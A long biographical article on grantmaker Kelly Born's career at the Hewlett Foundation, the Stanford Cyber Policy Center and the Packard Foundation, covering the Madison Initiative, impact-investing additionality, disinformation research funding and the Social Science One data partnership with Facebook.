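# Kelly Born's career: the Hewlett Foundation, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center and the Packard Foundation

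## Education, consulting and the first years at the Hewlett Foundation, to 2016

Kelly Born is an American grantmaker who has worked on US democracy and the governance of digital technology since 2012. She joined the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California as a fellow in April 2012 and became a program officer on 2 December 2013. In 2019 she moved to Stanford University as the first executive director of its Cyber Policy Center, a research and teaching centre on digital technology. She then returned to Hewlett to direct its Cyber Initiative, a ten-year grant programme in cybersecurity and technology policy. In January 2023 the Packard Foundation, another large Californian funder, named her the first director of its Democracy, Rights, and Governance initiative.

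A private foundation invests an endowment, usually the gift of one family or company, and gives part of the money away each year as grants. The Hewlett Foundation has made grants since 1967 and had about $8.6 billion in 2014. US tax law restricts how foundations can use their money in politics. Hewlett does not lobby, earmark grants for lobbying, or support or oppose candidates. It can pay for nonpartisan research and public education, and give general operating support, which a grantee spends at its own discretion. A program officer designs a funding strategy within those limits, chooses and recommends grants, and oversees them. Because grantees do most of the work, it is hard to say what any one program officer has achieved.

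Born's later work repeatedly refers to disinformation, which is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose, and misinformation, which is false information that people pass on without meaning to deceive. Someone who forges a notice giving the wrong election date and posts it is spreading disinformation, while a neighbour who believes the notice and shares it is spreading misinformation. In a 2017 paper, quoted in Golden State's *Stanford Cyber Policy Center's Kelly Born Discusses the Governance of Digital Technologies* (2020), Born defined disinformation more narrowly, tying it to an intent, generally on the part of state officials, to undermine public confidence.

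### Degrees and consulting

Born studied business at Pepperdine University, with a minor in economics, and earned a master's in international policy studies at Stanford, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Kelly Born*. Before moving into philanthropy, she was a strategy consultant at the Monitor Group, an international firm founded by the Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter. She also consulted at its nonprofit arm, the Monitor Institute, which helped foundations plan their strategies. Her clients also included Fortune 500 companies and US intelligence agencies. In Vietnam she helped officials and nonprofits write an economic plan for one of the country's poorest regions, and in East Africa she worked with nonprofits that wanted local development programmes to do more for women.

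Born did scenario planning for the National Security Agency and the CIA. In this method, a team describes several plausible futures instead of making one forecast, then asks how a plan would fare in each. One question was how far left Latin America might move under Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela. Her work on the method also appears in the book *Problem Solving, Decision Making, and Professional Judgment*, according to a 2018 conference biography, *Kelly Born*. She returned to scenario planning at Packard.

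Her biographies differ on the order of these jobs. The Hewlett Foundation's announcement of her 2013 appointment places her work in Vietnam during her time at Monitor and her work in East Africa after it. In the Golden State profile, she starts at Monitor, earns her Stanford degree, and then goes to Vietnam and to a microfinance job with the World Bank in Paris. Later accounts, including the Skoll Foundation's *Kelly Born*, place the Monitor Institute directly before Hewlett and her other jobs earlier. Two periods at Monitor, one before and one after the master's degree, would reconcile most of these differences, but none of these biographies mentions two. It is safe to say that she consulted for companies, governments and foundations before April 2012, and that this work involved intelligence agencies and Vietnam.

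### Paul Brest and the test for impact

Born came to Hewlett on a two-year fellowship under Paul Brest, then its president, and stayed on under his successor, Larry Kramer. She helped manage Special Projects, a fund for needs outside the foundation's standing programmes, such as education and the environment. She also helped launch the Effective Philanthropy Group, which tries to improve the results of grantmaking at Hewlett and other large donors. By late 2013 her main work was a set of exploratory grants on political polarization. That December she became a program officer for Special Projects as a whole, a job that still included the work on polarization.

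She and Brest also wrote an article on impact investing, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review published in autumn 2013 alongside a longer version, *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*. Impact investors invest in enterprises that they expect both to do some social good and to pay a return. Many funds promised both a full market return and a real social effect. Brest and Born did not rule this out, but they were sceptical about how much of the market achieved it.

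Under Brest and Born's test, an investment has impact only if it raises the quantity or quality of an enterprise's social results above what would have happened without it, a condition that people in development finance call additionality. The enterprise itself must therefore make a difference. In their example of a company that makes bed nets against malaria, the nets are an output and the fall in malaria is the outcome, but a vaccination campaign might have caused that fall instead. The investor must also have supplied capital that the enterprise could not have found elsewhere, or not as cheaply.

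In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $400,000 into a $1 million expansion that will produce 200,000 nets, and every 100 nets prevent one case of malaria. A fund might claim in its brochure to have prevented 2,000 cases. If an ordinary investor would have put in the same $400,000 on the same terms, the impact investor's contribution is zero. If nobody else would have, and the expansion would have stopped at 120,000 nets, the investor can claim the other 80,000. But if a government programme would have given 20,000 nets to the same households anyway, the investor can claim only 60,000 nets and 600 cases, less than a third of the brochure's figure.

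Investors who accept lower returns or higher risk can pass the test fairly easily, since ordinary investors would not offer such terms. Brest and Born thought that investors who want the full market return achieve nothing by buying shares in large listed companies, because even big purchases do not move those markets and the money usually goes to the previous shareholder. They allowed that such investors might pass the test in small private markets, where a specialist may see a good prospect that others have missed.

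The Stanford Social Innovation Review printed replies to Brest and Born from 18 people. David Wood denied that public markets are close to perfect. He argued that they favour short-term speculation, so large institutions with longer horizons might shift them, and that shareholders can also press companies directly. This weakens the claim about listed shares, although Wood argued only that investors could shift markets. Audrey Choi questioned the focus on whether one investment was decisive, writing that many people in the field care more about how to bring about change broadly and fast. That is a fair account of what motivates them, but an investor choosing between two investments still needs to know what each would change. A later essay in the same journal stayed close to Brest and Born's position, calling social impact at market returns "quite difficult, albeit not impossible".

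Brest and Born wrote about investments, which they tested by asking whether others would have supplied the money anyway. They assumed that grants can pass this test because no profit-seeking investor would fund the same work. A foundation still has to ask whether another foundation would have paid. Hewlett faced that question in 2013, when it was considering entering a field that others already funded.

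### The Madison Initiative

The idea for a democracy programme came from Kramer, a constitutional scholar and former dean of Stanford's law school. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Madisonian, and Not Going to Take It Any More!* (2015), he told the board when it interviewed him for the presidency that if nobody on any side could change public policy, everyone who worked on it was wasting time and resources. In 2013 he recruited Daniel Stid, a political scientist turned consultant, to run the work.

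The foundation spent that year on groundwork. With seven other foundations and the Foundation Center, which keeps data on grants, it sorted the democracy field into four categories and 18 sub-categories and mapped who was funding whom. It consulted more than 100 funders, researchers and political figures. It also commissioned papers from political scientists. Nathaniel Persily, who later helped bring Born to Stanford, edited them into *Solutions to Political Polarization in America* (2015). The board approved the Madison Initiative in March 2014, and Hewlett announced it on 8 July.

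The Madison Initiative set out to address polarization, by which the team meant the widening ideological distance between the two parties, their constant battle for control of the federal government, and the resulting gridlock in lawmaking. Its stated goal, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Update on the Madison Initiative in the Wake of the 2016 Election* (2017), was narrower: to create conditions in which members of Congress could deliberate, negotiate and compromise "in ways that more Americans support". The team took no position on which policies Congress should adopt, except for reforms to the democratic process itself. In 2015, Kramer gave two yardsticks: public approval of Congress, which had dropped from a historical range of 40 to 60 per cent to between 10 and 20, and the amount of legislation that members of both parties sponsored or voted for together.

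Stid made many small bets because nobody at Hewlett claimed to know which reform would work. He called this "spread betting" in Inside Philanthropy's *Inside the Madison Initiative* (August 2014). By then the foundation had made about $11 million in grants to some three dozen organisations. The money went into elections and campaigns, congressional reform, media and civic engagement, and research on democracy. The largest grant was $1.5 million over two years to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Two Yale political scientists received $350,000 for experiments on raising turnout in primary elections, where a small and partisan electorate often picks the candidates. FairVote, which campaigns for changes to voting systems, received $300,000. Kumu's *The Madison Initiative* describes how the team also used the company's software to map the causes of congressional dysfunction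 and checked its grants against the map.

By autumn 2015 there were roughly 100 grants, which went to groups on both the left and the right. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, received $1.5 million for work on the proper role of Congress, while the liberal Center for American Progress studied the effects of demographic change with conservative and liberal partners. Some on the right were still suspicious because a $1.5 million grant had gone to a Pew Charitable Trusts project on voter registration whose director had worked for a liberal advocacy group.

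Critics on the left complained more loudly. Niki Jagpal of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a foundation watchdog, called the effort "problematic" and wanted the money to go to Hewlett's existing grantees working on poverty, social justice and reproductive health (Daniels, 2014, *Hewlett Bets $50-Million to Make Congress Work More Effectively*).

In *Why Won't Foundations Like Hewlett Just Stand Up and Fight*, from July 2014, David Callahan, the founder of the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, argued that Hewlett had misread the problem. Citing the congressional scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein, he wrote that polarization came mainly from the Republican Party's sharp move to the right, while Democrats had moved to the centre. He argued that a programme that treated both parties alike would therefore miss the cause. He added that large reforms in American history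 had come from political combat and winning majorities, and that parties moderate after they lose repeatedly, as the Democrats had. He wanted Hewlett to fund voter registration and participation among low-income people and communities of color, which could shift the balance of power.

Stid replied a week later in the same publication with *We Are Partisans for Representative Democracy*. He wrote that both parties had changed and that the differences between them were "differences of degree, not of kind". He traced the split to long-running causes. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, southern conservatives moved to the Republicans and newly enfranchised Black voters joined the Democrats, which left each party more uniform. The growth of federal programmes in the 1960s and 1970s provoked a conservative counter-mobilization. Since 1994, control of Congress had changed hands so often that each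 party campaigned constantly. In response to the idea of beating the Republicans into moderation, Stid noted that they held the House, 29 governorships and 27 state legislatures, which he attributed to a closely divided country. He thought foundations on both sides had fed the conflict by funding rival visions, and that some of them now needed to support representative institutions for their own sake.

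Stid was more persuasive than Callahan about remedies. Callahan's plan needed the Republicans to keep losing national elections, and in 2016 they won the presidency. Stid left much of the diagnosis unsettled. His history explains why the parties diverged, but it does not show that they moved equally far, and a difference of degree can be large enough to matter when a funder decides what to fund. The Madison team changed its own position in its June 2017 memo. It now saw a "more fundamental divide" beneath the one between left and right, separating people who work within the constitutional system from people who seek to undermine it, and it wrote that Hewlett had to take a side on that divide. The memo listed many complaints about President Trump and Republican tactics, and fewer about conduct on the left. This brought the team closer to Callahan's diagnosis, but it still refused to join a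 progressive campaign against one party and pointed out that several of Trump's firmest critics were its own conservative grantees.

### Born's share, and the money

According to the Skoll Foundation, Born was one of two program officers on the democracy work. She covered campaigns and elections, money in politics, civic engagement and media. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Kelly Born to Join Cyber Policy Center as Executive Director* credits her with designing and carrying out the strategies on money in politics, electoral reform and civic engagement. The electoral reforms included redistricting, the redrawing of constituency boundaries, and ranked choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates and votes for the weakest pass to each voter's next choice. In 2013 she made her first grants on the effects of fact-checking, which led towards her later work on disinformation.

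Her role in particular grants is less clear. The FairVote and Yale grants fall within her area, but Callahan, writing about the early grantmaking, names only Stid and Kramer as choosing the grants. Born credits Kramer with the idea for the initiative. She told Golden State that it was the first major bipartisan philanthropic effort to improve US democracy and that no other major philanthropy was then working on polarization from that angle. Hewlett's own history supports a more modest claim, since seven other foundations already working to improve democracy had helped it map the field.

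The first phase also produced little evidence of the kind that Brest and Born had asked investors for. Outside evaluators worked alongside the team from the start. They put the plan to 17 experts in 2014 and surveyed grantees in 2015, but their first studies of groups of grants covered what the work was and how to improve it, and deliberately left impact for later. That is defensible in an exploratory programme, but it meant that the team had little evidence of impact when it cut its long list of hypotheses to three areas in 2016, and chose what looked promising. The three areas were campaigns and elections (the core of Born's portfolio), bipartisan relationships, and strengthening Congress as an institution. Civic engagement and media were no longer a separate main area.

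Sources give the initiative's budget as $50 million, $100 million or $150 million, each correct for a different period. In March 2014 the board committed $50 million over three years, which meant about $15 million a year in grants. In November 2016 it approved a five-year renewal worth $100 million, or $20 million a year. The Hewlett Foundation later gave the combined commitment as $150 million up to 2021. Born's 2018 biography cites only the renewal, as a "five-year, $100M portfolio", while her later Hewlett biography gives the eight-year total of $150 million. In 2020 the Hewlett Foundation turned the time-limited initiative into a long-term U.S. Democracy Program.

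The team sent the renewal plan to the board in October 2016 and presented it less than a week after Trump's election. It had considered his victory in one of its planning scenarios but thought it a remote possibility. The board approved the money and told the team to be ready to redefine the problem.

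## Funding research on digital disinformation, 2017 to 2019

By June 2017 the Madison team had added two problems to its account of what was wrong with US politics. In a memo to grantees and other funders, the Hewlett Foundation described a Russian campaign of hacking, propaganda and disinformation during the 2016 election, and a "post-truth politics" in which distorted and invented stories spread through partisan circles on social media. Until then the programme had concentrated on Congress. Kramer later explained that repairing institutions would not matter if citizens were misinformed about what those institutions had done.

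Born had made grants on fact-checking since 2013, and Hewlett had helped fund behavioural research on whether corrections change people's minds. She told Golden State that she had seen people's reading move online and wondered how this would affect democratic systems. After the election, this side interest became her main work.

### "The future of truth"

In *The future of truth*, an essay published by the Hewlett Foundation on 8 June 2017, Born defined the problem as a growing disbelief in objective facts. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, only 34 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans had said they found information from national news organisations very trustworthy. Born thought "fake news", in the strict sense of wholly invented stories, was a minor part of the problem.

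She wrote that few people want to share complete fictions with their friends, so the platforms had a commercial motive to remove them. The law could also punish anyone who knowingly published a falsehood. Neither remedy works on heavily slanted reports of real events. Readers like news that confirms what they already think, so companies that depend on their attention have a reason to keep showing it to them. Because slant mixes fact with opinion, a government committed to free speech cannot ban it.

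Born was more convincing about slanted news than about invented news. She mentioned the teenagers in Macedonia who made money from political stories online, a business that depended on people wanting to read and share them. US law also protects many deliberate falsehoods outside areas such as fraud and defamation. When she explained the programme to a reporter for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Commits $10 Million to Study ‘Fake News’ on Social Media* (2018), her examples were invented stories that the Pope had endorsed Trump and that a Washington pizza parlour was a front for child abuse. In 2020 she told Golden State that 95 per cent of problematic content "isn't 'fake'". The profile gives no source for the figure, and two years earlier the Hewlett Foundation had complained that nobody could yet say how much of the content on Facebook was disinformation.

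Born sorted remedies for disinformation by whether they act on the production, distribution or consumption of information. One example, similar to one she used later, is a misleading story about a new voting rule, aimed at a minority group in a closely fought district. A funder working on production would pay for better reporting on the rule. One working on consumption could pay for a fact-check or for lessons in judging sources. One working on distribution would ask why the platform showed the story to those voters, who paid to target them, and whether automated accounts had made it look popular.

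Most of the philanthropic money went into producing journalism. Born considered good journalism necessary, but she thought there was already plenty of it and that partisan noise drowned it out.

Born expected little from fact-checking because the most misinformed people seldom look for corrections, and those who do see one often reject it, judging evidence by whether it suits what they already feel. Even a reader who accepts that a claim about a candidate was false may keep the bad impression it left. Born also cited evidence that corrections on heated issues can harden the mistaken belief. She noted that this evidence was disputed, and later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect, but her argument does not depend on it. In an article that autumn for Media Impact Funders, a network of grantmakers, Born (2017) added that debunking a falsehood that took minutes to create can take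 8 to 15 hours.

News literacy, which means teaching people to judge what they read, meets the same resistance and takes years to show results. Born also warned that any side can misuse it by dismissing an inconvenient fact as something only the news-illiterate would believe. Her main objection was that it leaves the work to busy citizens, many of whom share articles after reading only the headline, while the people misleading them are skilled and highly motivated. In the Golden State profile she compared the problem to consumer safety, where the Food and Drug Administration exists so that Americans don't have to study the chemistry of shampoo. She still called universal news literacy critical.

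Born argued for working on platforms because they had changed how propaganda, an ancient practice, could spread. Until recently, editors decided what reached a large audience. Social media let anyone publish quickly and let advertisers target small groups. Born accepted that the platforms were designed for speed, scale and openness, but she wanted them to be harder for outsiders to manipulate. One means of manipulation is the bot, a program that runs an account automatically. A bot might, for instance, answer every post containing the word "guns" with a link to a biased article. Enough bots can make a fringe opinion look popular. Born cited an estimate that bots wrote about a fifth of the tweets on the US election between mid-September and late October 2016.

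The rest of her case was about what a new funder could add, a question close to the one she and Brest had put to investors. Many foundations already paid for journalism, fact-checking and news literacy. Few worked on the platforms, partly because the companies shared little data and few funders had expertise in technology. Without data nobody could measure the problem, let alone test solutions, so Born made data her first request. Her autumn article also included Persily's suggestion that platforms could disclose how their algorithms work and who buys their advertisements. They could also demote doubtful stories, delay them until someone had checked them, dilute them with professional reporting, or delete them.

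This focus is hard to reconcile with research cited in the essay, which found that polarization had grown most among older Americans, who were the least likely to use the internet and social media. The platforms were therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the polarization that the Madison Initiative was set up to address. Born acknowledged the finding. In another 2017 article, *A deep dive on misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and democracy*, she wrote that the team's thinking had evolved, and listed profit, prejudice and foreign power among the motives behind biased news. That is a good reason to study platforms, but it made the new work more a separate programme than a part of the polarization programme.

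### Ten million dollars for research

Hewlett explored the idea for about a year before the board committed substantial money to it. Its 47-page *Analysis of Philanthropic Opportunities to Mitigate the Disinformation / Propaganda Problem* (2017) reviewed possible solutions and listed the organisations and funders already working on the problem. The team interviewed more than 50 experts in the United States and Europe and commissioned a review of the academic literature on social media, polarization and disinformation.

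In January 2018 the Hewlett Foundation and the Ford Foundation brought together 50 academics, funders and company representatives to work out a research agenda. They discussed how much disinformation exists, who makes it, how it spreads and what might reduce it. They also discussed what scholars lacked, including large datasets, shared knowledge of who was studying what, and a way to get findings to policymakers quickly. Born was meanwhile hosting calls for other funders. By her account, these grew from two or three participants before the election to every major US funder interested in the subject.

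Hewlett made a few small grants during the exploration. One supported Arena, a project at the London School of Economics on the causes of misinformation. Another paid the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to study false news before Germany's election in September 2017. Born wanted to learn from European countries, which had dealt with Russian interference for longer.

In March 2018 the board added disinformation to the Madison Initiative's objectives, and the Hewlett Foundation announced $10 million over two years for research, mainly on social media. According to the announcement, Born had led the work of developing the strategy and would oversee the grants. In it she described journalism funders as working "upstream" and fact-checking funders as working "downstream", and said that Hewlett would work "midstream".

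The money was for three lines of research. Explanatory research would establish who supplies disinformation, how it travels across platforms, and how it affects people's political knowledge, beliefs and actions. Experimental research would test remedies, such as giving high-quality content more prominence. Ethical, legal and technical research would address privacy, free speech, voluntary regulation by the companies and the proper role of federal agencies.

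Born told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that she chose platforms because examining how "half a dozen or so" companies operate is far simpler than changing the habits of hundreds of news outlets and millions of people. Half a dozen companies are easier to approach, but if one of them refuses to cooperate, a large part of the subject is closed to researchers. Born knew this could happen, and told the same reporter that some companies were actively looking to address the problem while others were "a little bit in denial". She planned to divide the grants between scholars with a record of holding the companies to account and scholars with good relations with them and access to their data.

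She also thought it was too early for legislation, because there was little agreement on how to govern online speech without censoring it. Her comparison with the Food and Drug Administration suggests she had a regulator in mind, but in 2018 she was funding the research she thought had to come first.

### Social Science One

The chance to get data came within days. In early April 2018, according to Golden State, Facebook's leadership called Hewlett and Harvard University. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, was due to begin testifying to Congress on 10 April about data privacy and Russian disinformation. He agreed to let independent experts study Facebook's effect on elections. The company had an obvious interest in announcing the research that week, and the funders knew it. Omidyar Network, one of the foundations involved, said at the time that it was "realistic about the range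 of motivations of the players at the table".

The resulting partnership was called Social Science One. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Persily, a law professor at Stanford, co-chaired it and chose the other academics on the commission that ran it. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that supports research, was to announce the calls for proposals, select scholars and pay them. Facebook would supply the data, with protections for users' privacy, but no research money. It also gave up, for the first time, the right to approve findings from studies using its data before publication, according to Social Science Space's *Facebook, SSRC Bravely Reinvigorate Research Collaboration* (2018). In April, the council's president, Alondra Nelson, said it was "still to be worked out" how much money there would be and how Facebook would tell users that a study had used their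 data.

Seven foundations initially pledged money for the research: Hewlett, Knight, Sloan, the Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, and the Charles Koch Foundation. Social Science One later listed an eighth, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. The Koch foundation's participation mattered to Born, who told Golden State that she wanted a bipartisan group so that disinformation would not become a partisan issue, as climate change had.

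The same profile calls Born the "funder chair" of the project, while other accounts give the central role to the academics and Facebook. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* credits King and Persily with the model behind the partnership, and says that Facebook and the foundations together chose them as co-chairs. A joint statement from Social Science One and Facebook called the two bodies "the organizations responsible for initiating this project". These accounts are compatible with the profile, because Born organised the money and King and Persily designed the partnership. She had spent a year gathering the funders the project needed, and Clement Wolf, who led Google's policy work on information integrity, told Golden State that her conversations had laid the groundwork for later research.

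On 11 July 2018 Social Science One and the council invited the first proposals. Scholars would apply to study data described in published codebooks, and successful applicants would receive a grant and access to the data. The main dataset, "URL shares", covered the web links that people had shared on Facebook. Hewlett hoped that Google, Twitter and others would soon join.

Privacy was a problem from the beginning. Facebook was in trouble that spring because an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, yet the new project required giving academics more data. Rhea Kelly (2018), in *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study*, quoted an assurance on the company's behalf that it could serve researchers while "ensuring that privacy is preserved". Doing both proved slow, because detailed records can identify people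 even without their names. The data had to be coarse enough to protect users but detailed enough to be worth studying. In a progress report, Social Science One listed legal, technical, organisational, computational, privacy and security difficulties. In June 2019, eleven months after the call for proposals, King and Persily (2019), in *How to think about the Research Data Agreement with Facebook*, were still writing about the challenge of getting the project "fully off the ground".

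The funders then gave Facebook until 30 September 2019 to deliver the data it had originally specified, and recommended closing the project if it did not, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019). The council immediately stopped reviewing proposals. It promised to pay existing grantees in full whatever happened, and to support recently approved scholars who could work with the data already available.

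Facebook released another dataset in September, but not everything it had promised. On 1 October the Hewlett Foundation announced that the funders would not extend their support and that the original project would close by the end of 2019. The foundation wrote that "technical and legal complexities" had kept scholars from getting data as broad and deep as everyone, including Facebook's own researchers, had hoped.

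Facebook and Social Science One replied by thanking the funders for their help over a "planned one year term" and promising to carry on. Hewlett too wrote that the project would wind down "as planned". Both phrases are gentler than Nelson's statement in August that the project would close unless Facebook provided the missing data, and could be extended if it did. Writing separately, the academics at Social Science One were blunter about the company, acknowledging that the data was not what Facebook had "originally promised" in July 2018. They could point to some progress, since more than 80 researchers could now use CrowdTangle, a tool for examining activity on public Facebook pages, and scholars could analyse political advertising through the company's Ad Library.

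The frankest account from the funders' side is *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* by Drinkwater (2020), who worked at Omidyar Network. She was responding to an independent evaluation of the project by Amy O'Hara and Jodi Nelson, which Hewlett had made public, and she agreed that the project "did not succeed". She thought the biggest single reason was Facebook's failure to deliver on time. She also blamed the funders for making mistakes in setting up the project's governance in their haste to seize the opportunity, and for underestimating how hard it would be to get researchers the data. Omidyar Network had made its $1.35 million conditional on progress and never paid it.

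The project's rules kept scholars independent of Facebook's money and prevented the company from vetoing their findings, but gave the funders little control over the data. When Facebook missed the deadline, the funders could only withdraw grants to researchers, so Facebook lost only goodwill.

On 13 February 2020, after the funders had left, Social Science One announced that the full URLs dataset was available. According to PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays*, the announcement described the dataset as one of the largest in social science ever built. Drinkwater noted that the dataset gave locations only by country. Scholars could therefore use it to compare the United States with Germany, but not to study a campaign aimed at a single swing district.

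### The evaluation and the new strategy

A second evaluation, the Hewlett Foundation's *Combatting Digital Disinformation* (2020), covered all of Hewlett's disinformation work, including the Facebook partnership and the research grants. The evaluators interviewed people who knew the work and drew on secondary research. They found that the team had made "uneven progress according to its own metrics". Scholars knew more about disinformation than when Hewlett began, but still struggled to produce evidence that could settle a policy decision. Many academics did not know how to present their findings in a form others could use, and their ties to decision-makers were weak.

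The evaluators' most favourable finding was that Hewlett had played a "catalytic role" in the growth of a network of scholars and funders, which they attributed largely to the energy, skills and efforts of "the lead program officer". That officer was Born, whom Hewlett's 2018 announcement put in charge of the strategy and its grants. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Forum Q&A* also credits her with designing the strategy and carrying it out. Her successor arrived only in March 2020, near the end of the two-year grant period.

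Interviews are decent evidence of who brought people together, because those people can remember who called them, but weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Interest in disinformation rose widely after 2016, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that between 2016 and early 2018 foundations had put nearly $1 billion into newsrooms, think tanks and universities working on media. A network of disinformation scholars would probably have formed without Born, but it plausibly formed sooner, and included more funders, because of her.

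One of the strategy's main assumptions was that Hewlett could build an academic field, but the evaluators concluded that a single field was neither clearly possible nor clearly desirable. They thought disinformation was better understood as a topic that political scientists, lawyers, computer scientists and others approach with different methods. Born told Golden State in the same year, "We have a field now." She was right compared with the period before 2016, when only a handful of people discussed the subject, but the newcomers did not share a discipline, which was the evaluators' criterion.

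The evaluators also found a split between scholars who treat disinformation as a technical problem and those who see it as inseparable from race and power. Some interviewees thought Hewlett's grants lacked diversity. The evaluators disagreed because they had found a varied set of institutions and lead researchers, but they said the team had communicated its commitment to racial equity poorly.

Hewlett changed direction after the "discovery" stage was judged complete. Born's successor had inherited both the disinformation strategy and the older work on campaigns and elections, and at first planned to combine and update them. The pandemic, the rush to reorganise the 2020 elections and the public reckoning over racial justice soon convinced the team to rethink the strategy entirely, as the successor recounts in The Good Men Project's *Ensuring US Elections Are Accessible, Secure and Trustworthy*.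 The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 then made the danger of a rejected election clearer. The new goal was a well-funded, professionally run election system whose results the losing side would accept. Work on disinformation continued as one of three strands, alongside election administration and access to voting, now with the aim of getting state and federal policymakers to enact measures against the harm disinformation does to elections.

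## The Stanford Cyber Policy Center and the return to Hewlett, 2019 to 2022

Hewlett limits how long its program officers can stay, and Born was nearing her limit while Social Science One was still waiting for its data. She considered joining another foundation or a think tank, or starting a nonprofit. Then, according to Golden State, two Stanford professors approached her. They were Persily, whom she knew from the Facebook partnership, and Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia who directed the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. They wanted her to build Stanford's Cyber Initiative into a larger centre.

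Hewlett had also paid for that initiative, giving Stanford $15 million in November 2014 to set it up, according to the foundation's grant record, *Stanford University*. The money was for research on the security of computer systems and the ethics of cyberspace. It came from a Hewlett programme also called the Cyber Initiative, which Born later directed.

### First executive director

Stanford established the Cyber Policy Center in June 2019 with two faculty co-directors, Persily and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. It had four programmes. Persily headed the Program on Democracy and the Internet. The Internet Observatory, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, looked for coordinated manipulation campaigns. The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance worked on security and ran short courses for staffers and journalists. The Global Digital Policy Incubator dealt with human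 rights online. At its launch the centre published a report with 45 recommendations for protecting the 2020 presidential election.

Born joined the Stanford Cyber Policy Center after its launch. Stanford's announcement of her appointment is undated but describes the centre as already running. When Hewlett announced her return, effective 1 February 2021, it wrote that she had left "a year ago". These announcements are consistent with her starting at Stanford in late 2019.

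Stanford gave her title as "first executive director", while her later biographies at Hewlett and Packard give it as "founding director". Stanford's version is more exact, because the centre already existed and its directors were the two professors. The later title has some basis, since Persily and McFaul recruited her to build the centre up and nobody had held her post before. But readers may wrongly infer from it that she created the centre or led its research.

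Born was to develop new lines of research with the programme leaders, along with a curriculum based on policy cases, training for young researchers, fellowships for practitioners, workshops and executive education. She was also to be the centre's main spokesperson within Stanford and to the press, policymakers, technology companies, foundations and civil society groups.

By spring 2020 the centre had six programmes and a team of about 40. The two new programmes were the Program on Platform Regulation, led by the former Google lawyer Daphne Keller, and the Social Media Lab, where the communication professor Jeff Hancock studied how technology affects mental health. Golden State presents this growth as part of Born's directorship but does not credit her with recruiting any specific person. Professors ran the centre and may have been responsible for much of the growth.

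Her own work is easier to identify where it involved bringing people together. She helped host bimonthly calls among leading research centres and think tanks, and in spring 2020 the calls focused on the coming election. She had also planned with the Aspen Institute's Congressional Program to bring a delegation from Congress to Silicon Valley that March to tour the platforms and discuss privacy and free speech. It would have been the programme's first visit there, but it was cancelled because of the pandemic.

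She turned to webinars on technology and the pandemic instead. In one, advertised in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Tech and Wellbeing in the Era of Covid-19*, she questioned Hancock and two other specialists about how technology affects mental health, particularly among teenagers. She also worried about the election, because campaigning was moving online just as the platforms were focusing on self-harm monitoring and server capacity, which left less attention for moderating political content.

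Born thought that academic findings too rarely reached the people who could use them, a weakness that Hewlett's evaluators had also found in the research she funded. In an August 2020 interview with the National Endowment for Democracy, she said the centre was launching monthly policy briefings for governments and platforms and a weekly digest of technology policy news. That October, Hewlett gave the centre $53,000 for the briefings and a new website, according to the foundation's records. It is not documented whether policymakers acted on any of the briefings.

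The centre's best-known work in 2020 was its part in the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research organisations that tracked false claims about voting and passed what they found to election officials, platforms and the press. The centre's Internet Observatory, run by Stamos and his research manager, Renée DiResta, helped lead the Partnership. Born spoke for the centre, but the people who ran the project were responsible for the research and decided what to report.

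### Actors, behaviour and content

Born argued publicly in 2020 that any rule for digital technology trades some of one value for more of another, such as free speech for an accurately informed public, or privacy for transparency. Her example was the Facebook project. To protect users, the company had added random errors to the data, a method called differential privacy. Adding more errors protects users better but makes the statistics less useful, so somebody has to decide how much to add. Born thought society should make such choices deliberately.

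Free speech was the value that most limited what platforms could do about disinformation. Born told Golden State that when she entered the field in 2016, the discussion was about taking down false posts. That meant deciding what was true, which was little help with the slanted stories she considered the larger problem. By 2020 she preferred a framework from Camille François, then chief innovation officer of Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. It separates what an investigator can examine into the actor behind a campaign, the behaviour used to spread it, and the content itself.

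Suppose a Facebook page using the name of a neighbourhood association reports that a polling place has closed, and adds that voting is now a waste of an evening. The closure is real and the rest is opinion, so a fact-checker looking only at the content has nothing to correct. An investigator looking at the actor may find that a foreign company runs the page and poses as local residents. Looking at behaviour, the investigator may find that 200 automated accounts shared the post within minutes. Either finding gives the platform a reason to remove the page without ruling on whether its posts were true.

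Born wanted platforms to bar known disinformation operatives and to forbid bot networks, troll farms (offices of people paid to post under false identities) and "manipulative microtargeting". The first three are fairly easy to define, but microtargeting is harder because ordinary campaigns also show different advertisements to different voters. Deciding which advertisements are manipulative usually still requires judging their content.

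She also thought the platforms' part in spreading disinformation needed more study. She told the National Endowment for Democracy that the transparency reports of Facebook, Google and Twitter covered government requests and the removal of videos, but left out which content the companies' algorithms showed people. She cited internal Facebook research, published by the Wall Street Journal, which found that 64 per cent of people who joined an extremist group did so because Facebook's software had recommended it. Yet she said in the same interview that researchers still knew "very little" about how online disinformation changed beliefs or behaviour.

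Five months later, Born (2021) argued more confidently in *Can Digital Disinformation Be Disarmed?* that the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January had shown how easily online engagement can lead to action offline. Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers, published the article on 29 January. The rioters had certainly organised and encouraged each other online, but how many of them would have stayed at home without social media was the sort of question she had recently called unanswered.

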